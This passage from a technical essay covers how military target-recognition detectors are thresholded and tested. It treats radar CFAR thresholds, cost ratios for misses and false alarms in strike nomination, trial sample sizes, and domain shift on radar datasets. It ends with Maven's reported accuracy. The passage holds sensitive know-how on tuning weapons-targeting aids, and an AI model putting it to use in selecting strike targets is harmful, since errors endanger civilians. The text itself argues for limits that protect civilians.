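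A wood returns stronger radar echoes than a field, so a fixed threshold that suits the field will produce many false alarms in the wood. Radar engineers have long dealt with this with a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which sets a separate threshold for each cell of the radar picture based on the echoes around it. *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026) describes CFAR as an extension of Neyman-Pearson detection, in which the engineer fixes a tolerable probability of false alarm and then maximizes the probability of detection.

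The simplest version averages the echo power of N nearby cells and multiplies the average by a constant, α. It skips the cells right beside the one under test, so that a large target does not raise its own threshold. If P is the tolerable false alarm probability and the clutter follows the standard textbook model (an exponential distribution of echo power), then

α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1).

With 16 neighbouring cells and a tolerable false-alarm probability of 0.001, α is about 8.6, so the detector reports a cell only if its echo is more than about 8.6 times as strong as the average of its neighbours.

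This works while the neighbours resemble the cell under test. At the edge of a wood, the cell may lie among the trees and its neighbours in the field. If the trees return echoes twice as strong as the field's on average, the false alarm probability in that cell rises from 0.1% to about 2.2%. In a convoy, the detector can miss a vehicle because another is nearby. If one of the 16 neighbours contains a vehicle whose echo is 100 times as strong as the clutter, the threshold rises from 8.6 to about 62 times the clutter, and the detector misses a second vehicle whose echo is 50 times as strong. Some variants address such cases, including one that ranks the neighbours instead of averaging them, but *RF-LEGO* (2026) notes that CFAR methods still need expert tuning and remain sensitive to mixed clutter. Real clutter also tends to produce very strong echoes more often than the convenient statistical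 models predict, and Dudgeon warns that designers can underestimate false alarms as a result. Testers therefore still have to measure the actual false alarm rate, which *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) explicitly distinguishes from the rate set in the design.

Even a constant false alarm rate can be far too high, because it applies to each cell. A square kilometre at one-metre resolution has a million cells, so a false alarm probability of 0.001 per cell produces about 1,000 false alarms. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025), which concerns finding ships by satellite radar, derives the false alarm probability allowed for each pixel from the one allowed for the whole search area. It then requires a minimum number of bright pixels within a ship-sized window. CFAR also does not hold the detection probability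 constant. In strong clutter the threshold rises and weak targets fall below it, with no sign to the analyst that the search has become less sensitive.

Engineers can also apply a CFAR threshold to a neural network's output. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), a network stayed at or below the intended false alarm rate of 0.001 on its test set. It found more targets than the classical method only after the researchers enriched the training data, partly with radar profiles with no targets in them. A detector for ordinary photographs usually has one fixed threshold, so its false alarm rate changes with the scene.

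### Putting a price on each mistake

Each point on an ROC curve corresponds to a different ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss. Let p be the probability that an object is a target, C_false the cost of reporting something that is not a target, and C_miss the cost of failing to report a real one. Reporting the object has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

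(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed target and a false alarm are equally bad, the software should report anything more likely than not to be a target. This rule requires an accurate probability, and a detector's raw score may not be one.

If the software misses a missile launcher that may be about to fire, many people could die, and there may be no second chance to find it. If the staff judge a miss to be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should report anything with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%, of being a launcher. A false report that a truck parked in a town is carrying ammunition could endanger the people around it. Missing the truck matters less, because it will probably still be there in an hour and a drone can watch it in the meantime. If the staff judge a false alarm to be 50 times as bad as a miss,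 the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%.

In the launcher table, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 adds 940 reports, of which 40 (4.3%) are launchers. That is above 2%, so the extra reports are worth having. Lowering it again to 0.20 adds 9,010 reports, but only 0.1% of them are launchers, so they are not worth having. None of the four settings could meet a 98% standard. Precision can mislead because it averages strong reports with weak ones, so a list with 58% precision may include objects that have only a 5% chance of being launchers.

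The rule also shows why the score threshold should rise when targets become rarer. With 200 launchers in a million objects, the odds against any one object being a launcher are about 5,000 to 1 before anyone looks at the image. The image raises the probability of a launcher to 2% only if a launcher is about 100 times as likely as another object to produce that image. With 20 launchers, it must be about 1,000 times as likely.

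Someone has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Ratches, writing at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains that operational requirements fix the desired detection probability and false alarm rate, which determine the threshold. This gives the choice to military staff, but engineers make part of it too. Lekhak and colleagues gave mine pixels extra weight when training their neural network because such pixels were rare, and this kind of weighting tends to raise scores. If the scores are probabilities, a programmer who leaves the threshold at a default of 0.5 has in effect treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The commander who will answer for the strike is better suited to judge how bad each error is. An engineer can then turn that judgment into a threshold, with both recorded in writing. Even so, a commander whose own troops are within range of the launcher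 has more reason to fear a miss than a false alarm, and the people who live near the truck have no say in the decision.

Civilian deaths probably do not belong in this formula. If each report led directly to a strike, and a launcher would kill 50 times as many people as a mistaken strike, the formula would approve attacks on objects with only about a 2% chance of being launchers. An army attacking such objects would knowingly fire at about 49 harmless ones for each launcher. This might minimize expected deaths, but few people would accept it as a way of choosing targets. Under the law of war, attackers weigh incidental civilian harm against military advantage when the target is lawful, but even a large advantage does not justify directing an attack at civilians. The law also sets its own standard for how certain attackers must be about what the target is.

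The counterargument is that trading missed targets against false reports is unavoidable. Any threshold short of certainty accepts some false reports, a missed launcher may also kill civilians, and a commander who refuses to say how many false reports are acceptable to avoid a miss still makes that trade by choosing a threshold. For strikes, it is better to treat the risk to civilians as a limit. The staff first decide the largest tolerable share of false reports, then choose the threshold that finds the most targets within it. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) uses a measure of this form, maximizing recall under a cap on the share of reports that are false. A cap still permits some errors, but it stops commanders from using the danger of a possible launcher to justify striking an object that is almost certainly something else.

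### Cueing an analyst and nominating a target

How much a false alarm matters depends on what people do with the report. A cue marks a place for an analyst to look, and a wrong one wastes perhaps a minute. A nomination proposes an object for attack, and staff who handle it later may rely on its label without going back to the image. A detector used for both therefore needs a low threshold for cues and a much higher one for nominations, and objects that score between the two should get another look.

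The fullest public figures for a military system of this kind are old. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes tests of a three-stage US system that cued analysts to vehicles in radar images. Each stage had its own threshold. The last column of the table below applies the system's false alarm rates to the 140,000 square kilometres that planners expected a Global Hawk drone's radar to cover in a day.

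| Stage | Detection probability after this stage | False alarms per square kilometre | False alarms per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CFAR prescreener | 0.95 | 30 | 4,200,000 |
| Discriminator, which checks size and shape | 0.90 | about 1 | 140,000 |
| Classifier, which compares stored templates | 0.80 | about 0.1 | 14,000 |

If each false alarm took a minute to review, the discriminator's false alarms would occupy 97 people around the clock and the classifier's about 10. But the classifier also rejects one in nine of the targets that the discriminator had kept. Its false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only three false alarms in 30 square kilometres of Alabama. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.3 per square kilometre, or roughly 3,000 to 41,000 false alarms a day, even if terrain elsewhere is similar to the Alabama site.

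Look-alike vehicles caused further errors. Novak and colleagues tested an early version of the classifier on 244 radar images of a Humvee, a light military vehicle absent from its training data. It labelled 145 of them as an M113 armoured personnel carrier at one-metre resolution, and 37 (15%) at 0.3 metres. Analysts using the system could send the radar back for a 0.3-metre image, which is a sensible step between a cue and a nomination. But given the errors that remained at that resolution, a nomination would need other evidence as well.

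Recent military figures are scarce, partly because of secrecy. Ratches wrote in 2011 that he could not give precise data on the state of the art in an unclassified paper. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026), a civilian study, gives some idea of the range. It compares detectors that look for whatever the user names in words. In scenes with nobody in them, a detector called GLIP reported about 21 people per image at a threshold of 0.25 and raised at least one false alarm in every image. For three other detectors asked to find only people, between 63% and 79% of the false alarms overlapped people's belongings. Finding a lost hiker's belongings may help a rescuer, but the same report would wrongly indicate a person to a targeting staff.

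Threshold values are hard to compare between detectors. In *SAFARI* (2026), an autonomous inspection system used a threshold of only 0.12 because its detector gave low confidence even to clear, well-lit objects. In three baseline missions, it found 14 of the 17 objects that the researchers had planted, and its only false alarms were rubble it mistook for a human. The system also suppressed stray errors by combining repeated sightings, but this helps less when the same rubble looks like a person from every angle.

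Ratches reports that in ground combat, a threshold set too low can make false alarms so frequent that operators switch the aid off. Firing at a false target also reveals the shooter's position. One remedy is to show analysts only as many objects as they have time to check. If a team can check 500 places an hour, the software can show it the 500 highest-scoring objects. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) evaluates mine detectors in a similar way, by having an operator inspect a limited number of candidate locations. However, a fixed list stays the same length when an armoured division arrives, so it leaves out real targets when there are the most to find.

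Staff who work from a short list of nominations also need access to the lower-scoring cues, clearly marked as such on the screen. In the launcher example, a box drawn at the 0.20 setting is right about one time in fifty, while a box drawn at 0.95 is right about four times in five. Without the mark, the two could look identical on a map.

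## Designing a test that can support the claim

Once the staff have fixed an alarm threshold, a tester can run the detector on objects of known identity and count its errors. It is harder to show that the error rate will hold in places where the detector wasn't tested. In *Automatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory*, Pierson and Ross (2000) contrast ATR with breast cancer detection and factory inspection, where engineers understand the range of inputs well. They argue that the range in ATR is so large that performance in practice is extraordinarily difficult to estimate.

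The tester samples the places and conditions of intended use, establishes what was really there, keeps the test images separate from the training images, and sets the metrics. The tester then runs laboratory tests, followed by field trials, and reports the results separately for each condition.

### Sampling the conditions of use

Images of tanks on a desert proving ground are cheap to collect but are weak evidence of how well a system will detect targets when aircraft search farmland and towns. The think tank CNAS's model practices for military AI (2024) call for test data from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment. Within each type of terrain, the tester should choose sites at random, because people tend to pick places with road access and a clear view. Some sites should contain no targets.

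Testers usually include a much higher proportion of targets than a real search would encounter, because a realistic mix would need thousands of other objects for every hundred tanks. This doesn't affect the detection probability or the false alarm rate per object, but it inflates precision. The example detector, which finds 90% of targets and wrongly reports 2% of other objects, would score 98% precision on 100 tanks and 100 buses, but its precision was 31% when targets made up 1% of objects. Testers therefore have to recalculate precision for the expected base rate.

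Conditions can also combine in ways that separate tests miss. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, criticized the usual practice of changing one condition at a time. Suppose camouflage alone lowers detection from 95% to 85%, and parking the vehicle behind an earth bank does the same. A tester who adds the two losses will expect 75% for a camouflaged vehicle behind a bank, but the true figure might be 40%. A factorial design tests the combinations too, but it needs more test groups. For three yes-or-no conditions, it needs eight, while the one-at-a-time method needs four.

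Higdon also recommends testing a chosen fraction of the combinations to save money. But a tester who uses only four of the eight groups cannot separate the effect of camouflage from the joint effect of the other two conditions. His other proposals are to record details that nobody controls, such as the exact viewing angle, and to use logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no results, to estimate the effects of all the conditions at once. He demonstrated the benefits on simulated scores, so they depend partly on how closely his simulation resembled real detectors.

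### Establishing what was really there

Ground truth is the tester's record of what each object was and where it stood. Testers can make this record by having people label the objects in the test images. If the labelers cannot see a tank under a net, they leave it out. Missing the tank then doesn't lower a detector's score, and finding it counts as a false alarm.

Where possible, the record should come from a source other than the test image, such as satellite positioning receivers on the vehicles and crew logs. It must also match the time of the flight. If a truck drives away between the ground survey and the flight, a detector that correctly reports nothing will appear to have missed it.

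A few labelling errors can make even a perfect detector fail a strict test. Suppose a test includes 1,000 civilian vehicles and five tanks that the labellers recorded as lorries. A perfect detector will report all five as tanks and appear to make five errors in 1,005. That is about 1 in 200, the limit in the specification above, which leaves no margin for statistical uncertainty.

### Keeping the test images apart from the training images

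In its 2025 guidebook for AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense describes a common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of a dataset for testing. The developer may use the rest to train the model and compare settings.

How the developer divides images between the training and test sets matters as much as how many go into each. Suppose a drone films ten tanks on one range for a week, and a programmer assigns the frames at random. Almost every test frame will then have a nearly identical frame in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier. A network can score very well by memorizing those ten tanks and the ground beneath them. Assigning whole vehicles, sites and days to one set or the other removes these near-duplicates. The two sets may still share a sensor, a season and a team of labellers, so a separately collected test set provides stronger evidence.

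The department warns that if the test images closely resemble the training images, the results do not apply to new conditions, but if they differ too much, the model may fail without showing the tester anything useful. How to measure the right degree of similarity is still a research topic, according to the guidebook.

A withheld test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true detection rate of 90% and errors unrelated to those of the others. On a test with 100 targets, there is about a 70% chance that at least one version will find 95 or more. If the developer keeps that version and quotes its score, the score will overstate the detector's true rate because of luck. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a briefing by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), warns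 testers that they will almost certainly divide the data wrongly the first time and should save some for later.

The same briefing warns that the metrics chosen at the start will turn out to be wrong. Testers can allow for this and still fix the metrics in advance by revising them during development and freezing them before opening the final test set. If the results then persuade the staff that they measured the wrong thing, they need fresh images for the new metric.

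### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a supplier claims that its detector identifies 95% of vehicles correctly. A detector that misidentifies 5% of vehicles has a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of getting 59 in a row right, so 59 identifications without an error support the claim at 95% confidence. Testing 58 vehicles would not be enough, because the chance would be 5.1%. "95% confidence" means that a detector that falls short of the claim has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95% probability of being good enough.

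*False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems* (Leber and Pibida, 2020) tabulates the number of trials needed when the tester allows some errors. The same arithmetic applies to any independent trials with two outcomes. The last column below adds the chance that a good detector, with a true error rate of 2%, passes.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed to support 95% correct | Chance that a detector with 2% errors passes |
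|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |
| 10 | 336 | 92% |

The shortest test protects the buyer from a bad detector but rejects a good one 70% of the time. The tester has to choose a row before starting. If the tester plans 59 trials but extends the test to 93 whenever there is one error in the first 59, a detector with a 5% error rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of at most 5%.

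When a test produces no errors in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the error rate p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule works for area if false alarms occur independently. If a test over 300 square kilometres produces no false alarms, the upper limit is about 0.01 per square kilometre, compared with about 0.1 for a test over 30 square kilometres.

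Proving a very low false alarm rate therefore takes many trials. In Leber and Pibida's table, a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 trials with no false alarms, or 4,742 with one. The launcher search described earlier needed a rate of 1 in 50,000 to reach 90% precision. Proving that rate would require testing about 150,000 objects without a false alarm, and someone would have to confirm that none of them was a launcher. Mine-detection testers face the same problem, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems* includes methods for deciding how large an area of clutter to collect.

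The test needs more samples when the detector must pass separately in each combination of conditions. The specification above has 12 combinations: day or night, three kinds of ground, and nets or no nets. Supporting 90% detection takes at least 29 targets without a miss in each combination, or 348 in all. Showing that the detector reports no more than 1 in 200 civilian vehicles as a target takes 598 civilian vehicles without an error in each combination, or 7,176 in all. Adding snow as another yes-or-no condition would double both totals.

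Passing every combination is also much harder than passing one. Suppose the tester uses 167 targets in each combination and allows ten misses. A detector that finds 95% of targets everywhere has a 78% chance of passing any one combination, but about a 5% chance of passing all twelve. One that finds 98% will almost always pass them all. The supplier therefore needs a detector well above the 90% limit, or the buyer must pay for larger samples. Logistic regression can reduce the cost by estimating the effect of nets from all the trials at once, provided the model allows that effect to vary between places.

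### Why 1,000 frames of one tank are not 1,000 trials

A camera that films a parked tank at 30 frames a second collects 1,000 frames in about 33 seconds. If the detector recognizes the tank in the first frame, it will probably recognize it in the rest, because the vehicle, light and background have hardly changed. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent trials that such data are worth:

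effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the total number of frames, m the number of frames per vehicle, and ρ the correlation between results for the same vehicle, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.9, 1,000 frames of one tank are worth about 1.1 trials. Ten frames of each of 100 tanks are worth about 110.

Repeat passes over the same object still have some value. *Experiment design for measuring the probability of detection in remote sensing* (Torrione, Collins and Morton, 2014) studies sensors that search for buried threats, where another pass over the same object can cost less than burying a new one. It derives a formula for the value of an extra pass relative to that of a new object. Extra passes add most when the result changes from pass to pass, for instance because the sensor is noisy.

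### Confidence regions on the performance curve

Each point on an ROC curve combines two estimates, the detection probability and the false alarm rate, so its uncertainty covers a region around the point. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Confidence Intervals and Regions* (Kerekes, 2008) constructs this region by multiplying the probability distributions of the two estimates and enclosing the most probable 95% of the result.

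One example has 200 target pixels and 100,000 background pixels. The confidence regions span about 0.2 in detection probability, so if the measured detection rate is 60%, the true rate could easily be 50% or 70%. False alarm rates near 1 in 100 are accurate to within a few percent, but those near 1 in 100,000 are uncertain by orders of magnitude. The lowest point on the curve is based on one false alarm, and the usual 95% interval for a single event in 100,000 trials runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000.

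Even these regions may be too small, because Kerekes assumes that detections are independent. Detections in neighbouring pixels on the same vehicle are not, and 200 target pixels might come from a handful of tanks. He also treats overlapping regions as showing no statistical difference between two detectors, which is a cautious rule. If both detectors ran on the same images, the tester can count the targets that only one of them found, which may reveal a real difference even where the regions overlap.

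### The Pentagon's guidance and shared test software

The 2025 guidebook is advisory, and its main recommendation is that testers get involved before the developer settles on a model, while they can still influence which data the programme collects. Testers should also read the contract, because standard clauses on "data" may not cover the training and test images, and clauses on "software" may not cover the trained model.

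The department also wants testers to find out what the training procedure rewarded and compare it with what the mission needs. F1, a common measure, weights precision and recall equally. A detector with 90% precision and 50% recall therefore has the same F1 as one with 50% precision and 90% recall, although the first suits nominations better and the second suits cues. If the government cannot run the model separately, testers should check the complete system for faults typical of learned models, such as a large change in output after a small change in the image. The guidebook acknowledges that when the department wrote it, nobody had issued official guidance on how to verify and accredit training data. A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it is less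 relevant to an advisory detector.

CDAO's 2024 framework for operational testing applies to any test under realistic mission conditions, including early tests. According to the department's summary, testers should introduce realistic conditions early, examine the training data, create images designed to fool the model, and consider giving priority to unusual cases and to conditions with few training images. An average over a test weighted towards hard cases will understate ordinary performance, so testers need to report results for hard and ordinary cases separately. CDAO also advises fielding a system in phases.

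The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) supplies software for parts of this work. CDAO limited it to testing models and started with image classification and object detection, because many programmes could use the same tools. One tool, Terminus, divides a dataset into training and test sets while keeping subgroups balanced. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes dataset tools that find duplicates, estimate the lowest error any model could achieve on a given dataset, and look for correlations that a model might use as shortcuts, such as most tanks standing on sand. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* describes an application that combines the tools for testers who may not be data scientists.

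Another tool, RealLabel, uses a model's output to find possible labelling errors. If people recheck only the labels that differ from the detector's output in a final test, every correction will raise the detector's score, while wrong labels that match its output will remain. Rechecking a random sample of the other labels would reveal this bias. JATIC tests only the model, so it cannot show whether the complete system works in an aircraft.

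### Laboratory tests, simulation and field trials

In a laboratory test, the tester runs recorded images through the software. This is cheap and repeatable, and two versions can process exactly the same images, so it makes sense to eliminate weak models this way before paying for aircraft. But recorded images may not reveal a dirty lens, a poor video link or an onboard processor that cannot keep up.

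Simulation can add scenes that would be dangerous, rare or too numerous to stage. JATIC's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) instead degrades real images in realistic ways, and NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* explains how to run the altered images through a standard interface. Such tests are good at finding failures but are much weaker evidence of success, because a simulator may omit the feature that confuses the detector. Testing on ten thousand simulated tanks would give a precise estimate of performance in the simulator, but it could not replace the 59 real trials. The department wants testers to check simulations against live results, and cautions that existing methods cannot validate a simulation where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Simulation may be most useful for choosing which real trials to run.

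A field trial tests the sensor, aircraft, data link and software together. Crews should hide vehicles as an enemy would, and the people running the detector should not know where the vehicles are or whether a given flight will pass over any. This trial can check the contractual limits. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes an operational test as one that must also measure whether users can accomplish the mission with the system.

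Field trials are usually too small to prove a high detection rate on their own. Even if a detector finds all 20 vehicles in a trial, the result only supports a claim that its detection rate is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. A small trial can still check the laboratory result if it repeats some of the same conditions. If the detector found 95% of camouflaged tanks in recorded images but only 8 of 20 in the field, the tester should distrust the laboratory figure and look for the cause of the difference.

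### Reporting the results by condition

The report should give the number of trials and the supported claim for each condition, along with the software version and alarm threshold. In this invented extract, the last column gives the lowest detection probability consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Targets found | Observed detection probability | Supported at 95% confidence |
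|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open ground, day, no nets | 165 of 167 | 99% | 96% |
| Woodland edge, night, nets | 28 of 30 | 93% | 80% |
| Town, night, nets | Not tested | None | None |

Pooling the results gives 193 of 197, which would appear to support a claim of 95%, but most of that evidence comes from open ground by day. The woodland result does not meet the 90% requirement, and a unit searching a town at night for vehicles under nets would have no applicable test result.

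## Testing across sensors, weather, terrain and camouflage

A unit with no test result for its own conditions may be tempted to rely on the nearest one, such as a score from open ground by day. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use a domain shift. Some shifts reduce accuracy far more than others. In the radar tests described below, changing the radar frequency lowered a good classifier's accuracy by about seven points, while changing the terrain eliminated most of its accuracy.

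### When the targets look different, and when there are fewer of them

A detector can do worse in a new place because the objects there look different or because the mix of objects is different. Analysts may not be able to tell from their screens which has happened. Suppose a unit moves the detector from the earlier invented test to a new region, and its precision drops from 31% to 15%. Targets may simply be rarer there, at 39 per 10,000 objects instead of 100, and the detector still finds 90% of them, or 35. Or there may still be 100 targets per 10,000 objects, but they look different and the detector finds only 35. In both cases the analysts receive about 35 correct reports and 200 wrong ones, but in the second case the detector misses 65 targets instead of 4.

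To tell these cases apart, a tester has to place vehicles at known positions in the new region and count how many the detector finds. If only the mix has changed, the staff can recalculate precision and perhaps move the alarm threshold. If the appearance has changed, the old detection probability no longer applies, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

### How the picture changes with each sensor

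Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but its images are very sensitive to geometry. The brightest points in an image of a tank come from whichever plates and corners reflect the beam straight back, so they change as the aircraft moves. Radar images also contain speckle, a grain caused by echoes that reinforce or cancel one another. Dudgeon notes that changing the angle by a few degrees alters the speckle pattern significantly, even though the vehicle's outline hardly changes. A turned turret, an open hatch or a fuel drum on the back of a T-72 also changes the image. Resolution matters too, as the mislabelled Humvees in the 1997 tests showed.

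A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, so a vehicle stands out only if it appears warmer or cooler than the ground behind it. Suppose a parked tank's hull is 40°C on 30°C soil in the afternoon, and 6°C on 10°C soil before dawn. The tank looks bright in the afternoon image and dark in the pre-dawn one. In between, the hull and soil reach the same temperature and much of the outline disappears. Engineers call this thermal crossover, and it typically happens around dawn and dusk. A running engine adds a hot patch, rain evens out temperatures across the scene, and fog weakens the radiation before it reaches the camera. Training images from afternoon flights therefore show only one of the several ways a tank can look to a thermal camera.

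Snow, haze and the seasons change the colours and contrast of visible imagery, and altitude changes its detail. With the same lens, doubling the distance halves the number of pixels across a vehicle. By the Johnson formula, going from four cycles across a tank to two cuts an observer's chance of recognizing it from 50% to about 11%. Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt the software's tracking of a ship.

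### Why near-perfect scores on MSTAR say little

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still use images from the 1990s MSTAR programme. The usual test, called the standard operating condition, covers ten types of vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. Developers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle) and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists published scores that rise from 90% in 2001 to 99.95% in 2025.

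The training and test images are very similar. Their angles differ by two degrees, and most of the public images come from the same location. Researchers have defined other tests, called extended operating conditions, with larger changes of angle, different versions of a vehicle, or partly hidden vehicles. Zhou and colleagues report that models trained under the standard condition often do worse on these harder tests.

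Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much of the standard score depends on the vehicle. He trained one network on whole images, another on images with everything except the vehicle blanked out, and a third on images with only the vehicle blanked out. He then repeated this on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset that Liu and colleagues built at China's National University of Defense Technology, which contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. In the last column, the networks were trained on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested on images from a city, a factory and a wood.

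| What the image contained | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same terrain | ATRNet-STAR, new terrain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vehicle and background | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network still identified the correct MSTAR vehicle 73% of the time when the vehicle was removed from the image and only a thin frame of ground remained. Evidently, each vehicle type appeared on its own recognizable patch of ground. In new terrain that association was wrong, and accuracy rose by eight points when Shaya removed the background.

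The second row shows that the vehicle alone contains enough information for a high score on MSTAR, but a network trained on whole images may not use it. In a 2021 study cited by Shaya, Belloni and colleagues trained a classifier on whole MSTAR images and then removed the background from the test images only. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. The earlier worry that a network might learn the sand along with the tank is well founded, and a buyer can easily check for it by asking the supplier for scores on background-only and vehicle-only images.

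### Which changes do the most damage

Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers, changing one condition at a time. Two share the same network design but differ in their pretraining data, which was ordinary photographs for one and radar images for the other, SARATR-X.

| Change between training and test | Pretrained on photographs | Pretrained on radar (SARATR-X) | Best of ten classifiers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
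| None intended | 86.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 70.7% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarization, the orientation of the radio waves | 67.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to between 30° and 60° | 31.4% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 22.8% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Terrain | 15.8% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

Changing the radar band tests whether a classifier transfers between sensors. The classifiers were trained on X-band images, with a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, and tested on Ku-band images, at about 2 centimetres. When trained on Ku band and tested on X band, SARATR-X scored 89.1%. This is encouraging for a force that wants to use one model with two radars, but the two sensors were similar. Their images had the same resolution and came from the same collection campaign, with the same vehicles in the same kinds of terrain. Some of the background cues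 that Shaya found may have carried over from one band to the other. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested the harder step from a drone's radar to a satellite's.

Shaya examined the depression angle more closely, always using 230 training images for each vehicle type. Accuracy was between 83% and 89% when training and test angles matched. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. He tested angles in steps of 15°, so we can't tell from his results how quickly accuracy falls within the first few degrees.

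Gaps in the training images can also cause mistakes that the software makes with apparent confidence. In one experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other types at 15° only. At 60° the network named the 30 types correctly 69% of the time and the other ten only 9% of the time. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60°, accuracy was higher, at 22%. The network had apparently learned that anything seen from 60° must be one of the 30, and it labelled 90% of the 60° images of the other ten types that way. A unit that mostly encountered the 30 types would have little reason to suspect a problem with the rest. The software's confidence scores may not reveal the problem either, as the US Air Force learned in 2021 from an experimental detector that was usually wrong but still reported high confidence.

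### Training on simulated images

No army can collect radar images of every enemy vehicle from every angle on every kind of ground, so developers also train on simulated ones. The SAMPLE data set pairs real radar images of ten vehicles with simulated ones, so developers can measure how much accuracy they lose by training on simulated images. Researchers have trained classifiers on SAMPLE's simulated images and scored almost 95% on the real ones. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) explains that this test is too favourable because SAMPLE covers only viewing directions between 10° and 80° around the vehicle, and its makers matched their computer models closely to the actual vehicles. When Camus and colleagues made the test slightly less favourable in earlier work, accuracy dropped to 66%.

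For their own test, Camus and colleagues took ordinary 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles from the internet, trained classifiers on simulated radar images of them and tested the classifiers on real MSTAR images. Training on images from one simulator, which searches the 3D model for shapes known to reflect strongly, gave 80.6% accuracy. Images from another, which traces rays as they bounce, gave 86.4%, and images from both gave 87.9%. This is well below the usual 99%, but it may be better evidence that the classifier recognizes vehicles, because without real MSTAR images to train on, it could not have learned which patch of field went with which tank. They also report similar results on a second set of real images that the developers had never seen, with different vehicles and a different radar.

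The results by vehicle show how the mix of targets can change average accuracy. The classifier correctly identified 99% of the bulldozers but only 76% of the T-72s, and it mistook 20% of the T-72s for T-62s, an older Soviet-designed tank. Against an army that fielded only T-72s, accuracy would fall from 88% to 76% even if every tank looked exactly as it did in the test.

*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of the ground under the vehicle. Radar waves bounce between hull and soil, so a rougher surface changes the vehicle's own signature. Training on synthetic images without these bounces gave 77.9% accuracy on MSTAR, compared with 79.4% when the images included bounces from perfectly flat ground and 86.4% with the best of nine rough surfaces. In another test, on simulated images, accuracy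 fell by about 3.7 percentage points on average when the ground's roughness differed from that in training.

In the same paper, the researchers simulated dry, moderately wet and very wet soil and found that wetness made only a minor difference to accuracy. Falling rain, wet vehicles and snow cover still need real tests. ATRNet-STAR cannot supply them because Liu and colleagues collected most of its images on dry nights with a light breeze.

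### Maven's reported accuracy

The most quoted figures on a fielded military detector come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, states that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Livingstone's article on the Minab school strike, citing the same report, adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

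These figures are hard to use. Neither account describes the objects, the sensors, the number of images, the alarm threshold or the number of false alarms. "Correct 60% of the time" could mean that the software missed 40% of the targets, or that it found them all and misnamed 40%. The analysts may have had more time or better images. Their score may also have dropped in bad weather, but neither account gives a figure for that. The military uses Maven to help analysts, and the comparison doesn't show how they perform with that help.

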